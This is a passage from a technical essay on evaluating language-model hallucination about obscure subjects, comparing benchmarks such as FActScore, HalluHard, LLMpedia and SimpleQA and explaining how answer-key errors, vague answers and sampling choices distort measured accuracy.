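The score is the share of the model's claims that the text supports, which is 50% here. Researchers call this precision, but the term doesn't refer to how specific an answer a question requires.

In a short-answer test, the question determines how specific the answer must be. A model asked when the Bridge of Oich opened must give a year or abstain. If asked to describe the bridge, the model can give the designer and the opening year, or it can write only that the bridge is old and in Scotland. Precision therefore depends on which facts the model includes as well as on what it has learned. A model that includes only safe facts about obscure subjects could have nearly the same precision on them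 as on famous subjects, even though it has learned far less about the obscure ones.

Even so, in FActScore's tests of ChatGPT and other models of the time, the share of supported claims in biographies was lower for more obscure people. WildHallucinations, a 2024 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, used subjects from real conversations with chatbots. Models made more errors about the subjects without a Wikipedia page, which were about half of the total. Both studies tested models that are long out of date.

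Errors in those biographies were also more common toward the end of a sentence. Yeh and colleagues labeled each word or phrase in 157 of ChatGPT's biographies as right or wrong. The error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. Sentences in a biography tend to open with the person and end with a date, place or employer, which probably explains much of the rise. Numbers were wrong 36% of the time and people's names only 13%, no doubt because the prompt had already given the model the subject's name.

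Newer models do much better on this test. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had an error rate on FActScore of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. By 2025, then, wrong claims had become fairly rare in biographies of people with Wikipedia pages.

### When the examiner chooses the details

A test can require a long answer and still control its depth by listing the details that the answer must contain. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with subjects drawn at random from Wikidata. For each subject, the model must write an overview of about 200 words that includes three specified details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, his place of birth and his children.

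The marking separates failing to know the subject from getting its details wrong. A language model first identifies abstentions. A program then compares each remaining answer with the subject's Wikipedia description, using a score based 70% on similarity of meaning and 30% on shared words. An answer that scores too low counts as a failure to know the subject. For the rest, other models check the three details one by one, and a missing detail counts as wrong.

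Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models on ten sets of 150 questions. The table shows eight of the models. The third column is a percentage of the answers each model attempted, and the last is a percentage of the details requested in answers that passed the first check.

| Model | Abstained | Failed on the subject | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
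| QwQ-32B | 7% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 27% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 1% | 24% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |

Failures on the subject ranged from 8% to 62% across the 25 models, but errors of detail only from 24% to 52%. The average rate of failure on the subject was 55% for the five smallest models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters, and 12% for the large proprietary ones. The average rate of errors of detail was about 52% for the smallest models and 27% for the large ones. Robertson and colleagues conclude that large models usually identify the right subject but still lack many of the details. Of the large models' answers that passed the first check, about 40% had one wrong or missing detail and another 19% had two or three.

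The gap between small and large models in knowledge of details may be wider than these averages suggest. Details are marked only when a model has recognized the subject, so small models are marked mainly on better-known subjects, while large ones are also marked on obscure ones. Abstentions have a similar effect. GPT-5-mini declined half the questions, presumably the harder ones, and so avoided many possible errors.

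The first check is also rough. It agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the check on details, and it could fail an accurate answer for being worded differently from Wikipedia. The results would be more useful for measuring depth if they included both error rates at each level of popularity. Robertson and colleagues use popularity only to adjust each model's overall score for the difficulty of its questions.

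### Real sources and unsupported details

HalluHard, the benchmark behind the earlier comparison of obscure and invented artworks, requires models to cite a source for each factual claim. It was published in February 2026 and has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns.

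The designers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and drew five claims at random from every answer, up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. A judge with web access then checked whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. For programming, the judge read each whole answer and marked it hallucinated if it contained even one faulty installation step, import or function call. The programming rates are therefore percentages of answers, while the others are percentages of claims.

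| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
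| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

These models all date from 2025. Within each family, larger and newer models generally made fewer errors. Search lowered the average error rate for both models that had it, but made no real difference for GPT-5.2 on legal cases or for Claude on programming.

GPT-5-thinking's average of 65% is far higher than its 3.7% on FActScore because the questions are harder and the standard is much stricter. A citation fails if any part of it is wrong, such as the year or the page number, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. A true statement with the wrong source attached counts as a hallucination. The rates therefore measure how often a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find full support for the claim, which happens more often than the claim is false.

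The designers published separate results for citations and content for two models on the research questions. These results are more informative about depth. The last column shows the difference between the two failure rates, which is the smallest possible share of claims that cited a real work but got its content wrong.

| Model | Citation failed | Content unsupported | Real work, unsupported content |
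|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | at least 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | at least 22% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | at least 46% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | at least 45% |

Without search, Claude cited a real work for about 61% of its claims, but in roughly three quarters of those cases the work didn't fully support what Claude attributed to it. Search removed most of the faulty citations for both Claude and GPT-5.2. It also reduced Claude's errors about the content of the works, but even with search, GPT-5.2 attached unsupported details to real works in at least 45% of its claims.

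The designers suggest that many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. In the terms used for short questions, the paper is a fairly familiar subject and its findings are rare attributes. This would also explain why the programming answers contained more faulty function calls than faulty imports, since a package's name appears much more often than descriptions of each function's behavior. The explanation is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, but nobody has counted how often the training text states these details.

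Search doesn't always give a model the full text either. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read and summarize, rather than from reading difficult ones more accurately.

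Models also tended to make fewer errors on more popular subjects, at least in programming. The questions covered Python, one of the most widely used languages, along with R, Scala and Elixir. Python had the lowest error rate for 15 of the 17 model versions tested. GPT-5, for example, made errors in 29% of its Python answers and 62% of its Elixir answers.

In the three fields with citations, error rates tended to rise over the conversation. The designers attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found that 4% to 20% of the faulty references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. But the instructions for the legal follow-ups also required them to be specific, so later questions may simply have been deeper. In programming, error rates fell as later questions narrowed to a single function or bug, perhaps because a narrower question does not always require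 rarer knowledge.

### Claims that the reference text cannot settle

HalluHard counts an unsupported claim as an error. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) instead separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention, and its results look very different.

In one study, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles without access to any documents. The first was about Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who headed US scientific research during the Second World War. The model marked links in each article and then wrote articles on the linked subjects. An article's distance from the start is the number of links between it and the article on Bush. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page.

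| Links from Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | Not settled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94% | 2.0% | 4% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 184 | 85% | 1.1% | 14% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 168 | 80% | 0.6% | 19% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 134 | 73% | 1.4% | 26% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 111 | 69% | 1.2% | 30% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 102 | 56% | 1.0% | 43% | 96.5% |

Precision here is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and contradicted claims, so it excludes claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Precision barely changes with distance, while the share of excluded claims rises from 4% to 43%. The 4% figure comes from only ten articles, but the share also triples between the second link and the sixth.

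Subjects further from Bush seem to be more obscure, since Wikipedia had pages for 92% of those two links away and only 51% of those six links away, but distance is not a direct measure of obscurity. The table excludes subjects without a page. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims about a separate sample of those subjects against other websites they considered reliable, which supported 58% of the claims, contradicted 0.6% and left 42% unsettled.

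They conclude that, as the model moves away from familiar subjects, the available evidence stops covering its claims but the model doesn't produce more falsehoods. The figures can't establish this, because six links from Bush, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 56%, if every unsettled claim is false, to 99%, if every one is true.

There is also reason to expect false claims among the unsettled ones, because a Wikipedia page contradicts an invented founding year only if it gives the real one. If the page on a small town omits the year, the invented year counts as unsettled and doesn't affect precision. Short pages on obscure subjects omit more, so a judge has fewer chances to catch an error. The steady precision is good evidence that GPT-5-mini rarely conflicts with what Wikipedia covers, but it is little evidence of whether the model's other claims are true.

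The pattern appears in more than one model. Saeed and Razniewski also had Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 write about 120,000 articles each, then compared subjects that all three models had chosen with random samples of each model's own subjects. Only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three collections, and Wikipedia covered these better. Outside these common subjects, the proportion of supported claims fell from 79% to 65% for Llama and from 89% to 79% for GPT-5-mini, while precision fell by no more than 1.1 points for any model.

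GPT-5-mini's error rate on the three benchmarks varied widely with who chose the details and what counted as an error. When the model chose its own subjects and claims, Wikipedia contradicted about 1% of its claims. When Robertson and colleagues chose three details, it got 28% wrong or left them out, even after declining half the questions. When it had to give a supporting source for each claim about research, 93% of its claims failed. The subjects also differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of who chooses the details, but the first figure alone would badly mislead a reader about how far to trust the model on details.

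### How short and vague answers raise precision

A model can raise its precision with no gain in knowledge by writing less or leaving out its least certain details. Suppose one model makes three correct claims about the Bridge of Oich: that it is in Scotland, is old and is a suspension bridge. Another makes ten claims, including the designer and the year, and gets eight right. The first model's precision is 100% and the second's is 80%, although the second gives the reader more than twice as many true facts.

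To limit this problem, HalluHard draws the same number of claims from every answer, which keeps long answers from dominating a model's average and reduces the amount of checking. But a random sample of claims has, on average, the same precision as the answer it comes from, so five vague but correct claims still score higher than five detailed ones that include a mistake.

The sampled error rate also doesn't show how many errors a reader will encounter. On legal cases, Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 46% at its lowest reasoning setting and 45% at its highest. But at the highest setting it cited 1,073 different sources, up from 734, and the judge had 1,454 claims to check, up from 1,184. The number of faulty claims among them therefore rose from about 547 to about 651.

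A recall measure deals with short answers more directly. The tester sets a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If S is the number of supported claims in the answer, recall R is S / K, up to a maximum of 1. The usual way to combine it with precision P is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The result depends on K, as the two answers about the bridge show.

| | Three vague claims | Ten detailed claims |
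|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 3 | 8 |
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Recall if K = 10 | 30% | 80% |
| F1 if K = 10 | 46% | 80% |
| F1 if K = 3 | 100% | 89% |

With K at 10, the detailed answer scores much higher, but with K at 3, the vague one scores higher. Choosing K is especially hard when subjects differ in fame. There may be hundreds of documented facts about the Golden Gate Bridge and fewer than ten about a minor footbridge. If K were the same for both, recall would be lower for the footbridge even if the model knew everything written about it.

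Recall also counts a vague claim as much as a precise one, so a model could reach K by adding safe statements. Weighting each claim by its informativeness, as Yona and colleagues do for short answers, would make this less effective. Robertson and colleagues list the required details in the prompt, so they don't need to choose K. A model then gains nothing by leaving out the designer or the year, because a missing detail counts the same as a wrong one.

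## Why obscure answers are hard to check

All of these scores depend on someone knowing the right answer. A short question needs a correct answer key, and a claim in a long reply needs a reliable source to check it against. Anyone can look up when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. But the opening date of a village footbridge may appear in only one local history, and the person marking the test may be unable to find the book or to tell whether it is right. Test designers can leave such questions out, which limits their tests mostly to well-known facts, or include them and accept more mistakes in the answer key.

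### What SimpleQA leaves out

Wei and colleagues made reliable answer keys their first priority when they built SimpleQA. A human annotator wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time, and supplied a web page supporting that answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites.

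These rules exclude any fact that only one website states, however well established. They also tend to exclude facts that the second annotator can't find or understand, which probably rules out much specialist content. Few people could answer SimpleQA's questions from memory, but most of the answers are easy to look up. Wikipedia was a source for about 80% of the questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% right when it can search the web.

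To estimate how many keys were still wrong, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic judge marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the researchers then read all 56:

- 15 were right, and the judge had made a mistake.
- 13 were the annotator's own errors. Seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the source that the annotator cited.
- 28 revealed a real fault in the question or its key.

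Those 28 faults give the published error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. For others, good sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A few had two correct answers, such as one about the year the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

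The true rate could be higher, because this check finds only the keys that the third annotator disagreed with. Three people who read the same mistaken Wikipedia article would give the same wrong answer.

Google researchers later produced SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions selected from the original. They removed near-duplicates, evened out the mix of topics and reconciled conflicting sources. This should make the answer keys more accurate, but the set still lacks the obscure facts that the original rules excluded.

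### Checking claims without a key

To test HalluHard's automatic judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check by hand ten answers to research questions, which contained just over 120 claims. The work took about ten hours, or five minutes a claim, because the students had to understand each paper before deciding whether it supported the model's claim. HalluHard checks up to 1,500 claims per model in this field, which would take 125 hours at the same speed.

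Even with that much time, the students disagreed about whether the source supported the model's statement for 7.5% of the claims. Usually one of them wanted the paper to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The program that extracts claims for the automatic judge also found three valid claims that both students had missed and four that one of them had missed.

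Fan and colleagues compared their judge with SAFE, an older one that reads only the snippets in search engine results. Their judge opens web pages and PDF files, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. They also tested an OpenAI model with web search. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the students' consensus, and how often the students agreed with each other.

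| Checker | Whether the cited work exists as described | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students, with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's full-text judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, reading snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Snippets are usually enough to confirm that a paper exists, but less often to confirm what it says. One claim concerned the effect of leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, on a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described only a general review of the subject. The full-text judge opened the review and found the relevant discussion.

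Missing text explains about half of the cases where the full-text judge was right and SAFE was wrong. The rest came from differences in how strictly the judges read the wording. The six-point gap also amounts to only about seven claims. Reading the full text probably helps, but this test can't show by how much.

High agreement can also be misleading when most claims fail, as they did on HalluHard's research questions for models without search. If most claims in the ten answers also failed, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the students most of the time. In a separate check, a human reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 86% of those about content. The reviewer was assessing decisions the judge had already made, which may have encouraged agreement.

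The person a biography describes can check it much faster than another person can. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher who is not widely known, asked 33 models for his own biography. Some gave the wrong year for his PhD, and one invented an interest in photography. Another person could look up the year, but would probably find no page saying that photography is not one of his hobbies. Even Monperrus was not perfectly consistent, reporting eight errors for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another.

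Monperrus then gave five models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked which of those statements appeared in each biography. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged errors that were real with the share of real errors that were flagged, ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, missed one in eight of the listed errors, and it had made four errors in its own biography of him. The judges could not use the list to find new errors, so a good score shows only that a model can recognize mistakes someone else has already identified.

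Comparing a short reply with an answer key is much easier. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their judge's decisions and disagreed with only two, and Li estimates that the judge in the seven-tier test is wrong in 0.1% to 0.2% of cases. So for short questions, errors in the key are likely to matter more than errors by the judge.

### Wrong keys and shared names

Li took many of the harder questions and their answers from Wikidata. In five rounds that mixed different kinds of fact, Li checked 119 candidates for the two hardest tiers against other web sources, and 40 failed. The failure rate is 33% to 46% in Li's summary, but 28% to 38% when calculated from the counts for the individual rounds. In two other rounds, limited to the kinds of fact that had proved most reliable, only one candidate in 30 failed.

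The table gives the approximate share of candidates that passed for five kinds of fact. Each figure comes from a small number of checks.

| Kind of fact | Passed | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | – |
| Founding year | 95% | The date of a building instead of the institution |
| Sculptor | 70% | The foundry that cast the bronze |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the original story |
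| Company headquarters | 25% | An address the company has left |

The kind of fact matters a lot. Li didn't run the same check on easy questions, so these figures can't show whether or how quickly faults increase with obscurity. An increase is plausible because fewer people read obscure entries and notice their mistakes.

Unclear questions were a more common problem than wrong answers. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Li rewrote 64 questions to add details such as the country or region, replaced another 51 and corrected four answers. A later automatic check flagged 89 questions, 6.4% of the released set, and Li left them out of the results. Of these, 59 named a researcher who shares a name with another, 29 named a place or institution whose name is not unique, and one had a wrong answer in the key. Most were in tiers 3 to 7.

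These faults can make a question look deeper than it is. When Li corrected the answer keys of five questions in tier 7, all five moved to tier 5, because some models marked wrong had been right. When Li added identifying details to other candidates for tier 7, about 30% of them moved to tier 5. But details such as a year or a country can also help a model recall the fact, which may explain part of that change. Removing the 89 flagged questions changed Li's size estimates for individual models by less than 5%, so the effect on the whole test was small.

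Other tests contain many more ambiguous names. *LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) examined PopQA and two similar tests, WITQA and EntityQA, and found that between 8% and 30% of the questions about rare entities used a name shared by more than one entity. For example, PopQA's question about a film's director doesn't distinguish between two films with the same title. A model that names the director of the better-known film has interpreted the question reasonably, but gets no credit if the answer key refers to the other film.

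Ambiguous names probably affect questions about obscure subjects much more than questions about famous ones. People and models usually take an ambiguous name to refer to the most famous subject with that name, and when the question is about a famous subject, that is usually the one in the answer key. When Xion and colleagues made clear which subject each question was about, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%, though the typical gain was smaller. Systems that retrieve documents gained more than models answering from memory, perhaps because a search for an ambiguous name often returns pages about the wrong subject. The low scores for rare subjects on PopQA are therefore partly due to unclear questions.

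### Facts on which sources disagree

Adding details doesn't help when good sources give different answers to the same clear question. SimpleQA's rules are meant to exclude such questions, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects them in a test called ElephantBench. The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. They used a language model to compare pages on related subjects and find incompatible statements about the same detail. They then made two wordings of a question for each of 4,127 conflicts, giving 8,254 candidates. They kept 1,094 after finding independent support for each answer, having people review the evidence and removing duplicates.

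Many of the subjects are famous, and only the disputed detail is obscure. Sources disagree on whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910, apparently because some give the day of her baptism. They also disagree on whether Grameen Bank was founded in 1974 or 1976, and whether Mary Leakey discovered the Laetoli footprints in 1975 or 1978. In other cases, later reports correct an early one, such as a count of 78 votes instead of 80 for a marriage bill in New Zealand's parliament.

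The models were instructed to give every version they knew. Kimi K3, the best of the 32 tested, gave both answers to 52% of the questions and only one to 45%. An ordinary test accepts only one answer per question. If a tester had chosen that answer at random, they would have marked about half of Kimi K3's single answers wrong (23% of all questions), even though each one has a good source.

The actual loss would probably be smaller, because testers and models both tend to favor the version that appears on more pages. Pan and colleagues found that models more often gave only one version when many more documents supported one version than the other. A model that gives both versions could score lower than one that gives only the common version, because SimpleQA counts a reply as wrong if it adds an answer that contradicts the key.

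These percentages show that an answer can differ from the key without being a hallucination. They don't measure how common disputed facts are, because the researchers selected every question for disagreement.

Marking replies against two answers also makes the judge's task harder. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the ElephantBench questions, judged the replies and was one of the models tested. Three graduate students marked replies from four models and agreed with its marks in 90% to 93% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.82 and 0.88. The judge gave all four models slightly too much credit for complete answers. The excess was largest for its own replies, at 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the other models.

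### How wrong keys create a false decline

If deeper questions have more wrong keys, accuracy will appear to fall even when a model knows deep and shallow facts equally well. Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys, and suppose that none of the model's replies, right or wrong, ever matches a wrong key. Then:

Measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy

Suppose that at every depth a model gets 60% of questions right, gets 20% wrong and abstains on 20%. Its true error rate among the questions it answers is 20 / 80 = 25%. The table shows what a tester would measure as the answer keys get worse.

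| Wrong keys | Measured accuracy | Measured error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58% | 27% |
| 15% | 51% | 36% |
| 25% | 45% | 44% |
| 33% | 40% | 50% |

Accuracy appears to fall by 18 points and the error rate among answers appears to nearly double, although the model is equally reliable throughout. The 3% is SimpleQA's estimated error rate, and 33% is close to the failure rate in Li's mixed rounds. Li repaired or dropped the candidates that failed, so 33% is closer to what a tester might get by using obscure database entries without checking them.

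The false decline is smaller if models repeat the answer key's mistakes, which may happen when the model's answer and the key's come from the same web page. If e is the share of questions with wrong keys, and m is the share of those questions on which the model gives the key's wrong answer, measured accuracy is (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × m. With e at 33% and m at 30%, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 50% instead of 40%. The measured score is closer to the true one, but only because the test counts some false answers as correct.

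Selecting questions that a model fails raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and that a model correctly answers 90% of the others. It will appear to fail all 300 faulty questions, along with 970 sound ones. If the tester keeps only these 1,270 questions, about 24% of them will have wrong keys. A better model would fail fewer sound questions, so the faulty share would be even higher.

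Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions in a similar way, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. If each attempt was a separate question and 3% had wrong answer keys, about 2,100 faulty questions could have passed, or 16% of those that did. The organizers then relied on expert reviewers to find them. Tier 7 of Li's test has the same weakness because it contains only questions that all six landmark models failed.

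Even so, wrong keys can't plausibly explain the largest declines. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 94% in tier 5 and 22% in tier 7. If its true accuracy were the same in both, at least 77% of the keys in tier 7 would have to be wrong.

Smaller declines are less certain. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40% in the head to 19% in the tail. Nobody has published the share of wrong answer keys in each band, but if it were 3% in the head and 33% in the tail, GPT-4's true accuracy would be about 41% and 28%, and wrong keys would account for about 8 of the 21 points of the decline.

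## How to build a test that samples depth deliberately

To measure how reliability falls with depth, a tester needs enough questions at every depth and answer keys that are about equally sound throughout. Building such a test takes six steps:

1. Define the population of facts, such as the locations, opening years and designers of all the bridges in a public database.
2. Choose measures of depth that don't depend on the tested models, such as page views or document counts.
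3. Divide the population into strata by those measures.
4. Draw facts at random from each stratum, in numbers large enough to score it separately.
5. Write a question for each fact and verify the answer.
6. Put the questions to the models and report the results for each stratum as a reliability curve.

The second step rules out tiers like Li's, which depend on six models' answers, and difficulty weights like Robertson and colleagues', which come partly from models' scores. If a question counts as deep because models fail it, accuracy has to fall with depth. Page views only roughly indicate how often texts state a fact, but using them to measure depth doesn't guarantee that accuracy will fall.

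### Sampling rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues followed most of these steps to build RiDiC, their set of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Their program retrieves every member of a class from Wikidata, collects each one's name, location and popularity, draws a sample from each popularity tier, and saves Wikipedia text for checking the language models' claims.

| | Rivers | Disasters | Car models |
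|---|---|---|---|
| In Wikidata | 426,449 | 6,948 | 12,917 |
| With an English Wikipedia page | 40,914 | 3,706 | 7,347 |
| With a page not marked as a stub | 17,783 | 3,413 | 6,445 |
| Sampled from the head | 81 | 20 | 100 |
| Sampled from the torso | 200 | 92 | 200 |
| Sampled from the tail | 719 | 888 | 700 |

The head, torso and tail each account for a third of the class's page views in 2024. The researchers wanted 100 subjects from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail. The head had fewer than 100 rivers and fewer than 100 disasters, so they took all of them and added more from the tail. Where they could, they also spread the sample evenly across four regions of the world.

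They left out stubs, pages Wikipedia's editors consider too short, because a page of one or two sentences can't confirm much of a long answer. This is reasonable, but requiring an English Wikipedia page had already excluded about 90% of the rivers in Wikidata. Leaving out stubs raised the total to 96%, which probably includes most of the obscure rivers. A test with short questions could keep many of these rivers, because it needs a reliable source for only one fact about each.

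The tiers are also too broad for a detailed curve. The tail tier includes both the 1977 Vrancea earthquake, a major disaster in Romania, and the 2010 Salang avalanches in Afghanistan. Bands that each cover a tenfold range of page views would give the curve more points and show where in the tail accuracy falls.

RiDiC includes one comparison that holds the attribute fixed. It checks the river lengths in models' long answers against Wikidata. GPT-5's root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, was 51 km for rivers in the head, 67 km in the torso and 99 km in the tail, even though popular rivers are generally longer. A few bad Wikidata entries could distort these averages. For example, Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

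### Why models cannot write the deep questions unaided

Asking a language model for obscure questions doesn't work well, though it would be much easier than sampling a database. Li asked GPT-5 for questions at different levels of obscurity and varied the region and subject area for range. About 82% of the candidate questions fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt specified. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, could therefore answer most of GPT-5's questions.

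Li's explanation is that a model can't reliably supply answers about facts it hasn't learned. It could still generate a question about when an obscure bridge opened, but someone else would have to find the date.

Older models had a similar problem even when they didn't have to write questions. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill in the blanks in general rules, such as one about which dishes a person with a given allergy can't eat. Telling the models to use less frequent terms didn't make their statements any less probable, as scored by another language model. The researchers tried ten versions of the instruction, with similar results. They got rarer statements only by filling in one blank at a time and keeping the least probable options.

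Models can still write the questions if the facts come from another source. GPT-5 wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience this way. For the harder tiers of the seven-tier test, Li selected institutions and places from Wikidata by page views, and computer scientists from a publication catalog by citations. A template then turned each fact into a question and added an identifying detail, such as the country, from a different field of the record.

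### Questions from people who know the answers

Databases contain little of what a nurse, a bridge engineer or a local historian knows. People like these can write questions that no model or outsider could, but a tester may then be unable to mark the replies. The solution is for the writers to record the evidence along with the question:

- the answer, with any other wordings or levels of detail that should count as correct;
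- the passage that supports it, copied or photographed if the source is hard to find;
- likely wrong answers, such as the year when work on a bridge began instead of the year it opened;
- the date on which the answer was true, if it could change.

If each question comes with a record of the relevant facts, a person with no training in the field can check a reply against it. For example, each of Li's questions about computer scientists has a file listing the scientist's field, institutions, main co-authors and named systems, so the judge doesn't need to have heard of the scientist. If a source is unpublished, a second expert should check it before the question goes into the test.

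Question writers shouldn't decide how deep their own questions are. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by NIST, the US standards agency, describes results for 22 models on GPQA Diamond. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may have been inaccurate even for people.

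Experts who choose their own facts also tend to pick memorable ones. It is better to draw the subjects at random, ask every expert for the same list of attributes, and estimate depth separately by counting documents.

### A grid of subjects and attributes

A tester can separate the effects of entity popularity and attribute rarity by varying both in a grid. Suppose the tester draws 200 bridges from each of three popularity bands and asks what each one crosses, when it opened and who designed it. Before asking, the tester reads a sample of documents about bridges to confirm that they state what a bridge crosses most often and who designed it least often. The tester also asks the same questions about 200 invented bridges. The figures below are made up to show how to read the results.

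| Bridges | What it crosses | Opening year | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, correct | 96% | 78% | 60% |
| Torso, correct | 84% | 41% | 22% |
| Tail, correct | 55% | 12% | 5% |
| Invented, answered | 40% | 25% | 8% |

Each column shows the effect of popularity for one attribute, and each row shows the effect of the attribute for the same bridges. Accuracy falls from head to tail by 41 points on what a bridge crosses and by 66 on its opening year. A test limited to what famous bridges cross and who designed obscure ones would show a fall from 96% to 5%, but not how much of it came from the subject and how much from the attribute. Some attributes also have answers that are easier to guess, so a fuller grid would include several attributes at each level of rarity.

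The invented bridges show how readily the model guesses. In this example, it gives an answer for 40% of them, so some of its correct answers about the tail may be guesses based on the bridges' names. The control can't show how many, because no answer about an invented bridge is right. To estimate that, the tester could ask people to guess what the real bridges cross from their names alone.

The invented names should resemble the real ones, and the tester should check that none exists. Even then, the control probably underestimates how often models guess about real but obscure bridges, since Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones.

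*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) comes close to this design, though without invented subjects. It sorts facts by how often their two entities appear together in a collection of text: fewer than 5 times, 5 to 19 times, or at least 20. Each band has 500 facts spread almost evenly over the same 12 relations, so a difference between bands can't come from a different mix of relations. But each band has only 41 or 42 facts per relation, so the result for a single relation in one band has a margin of error of about 15 points.

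### How many questions each stratum needs

The margin of error depends on the number of questions in the stratum, not in the whole test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. For 200 questions at 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the margin is about plus or minus 7 percentage points.

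Comparing two strata takes more questions, because both results are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist, each stratum needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

If both accuracies are near 50%, this gives the following numbers:

| Difference to detect | Questions in each stratum |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
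| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |

Two hundred questions per stratum are therefore enough to detect the large drops in accuracy between common and rare subjects, but not to locate a small bend in the curve.

Asking about both attributes of the same bridges can reduce the number of bridges needed. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions, and the same method works for comparing two attributes. If the scores on the two attributes have a correlation of 0.5, the number of bridges needed to detect a 5-point difference falls by half, to about 785.

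Several questions about the same bridge are not independent, however, so a tester who averages across the grid can't treat 600 questions about 200 bridges as 600 separate pieces of evidence. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Asking each question several times also helps, but it reduces only the effect of random variation in the replies, not the effect of which questions the tester happened to draw. In Miller's example, asking each question four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

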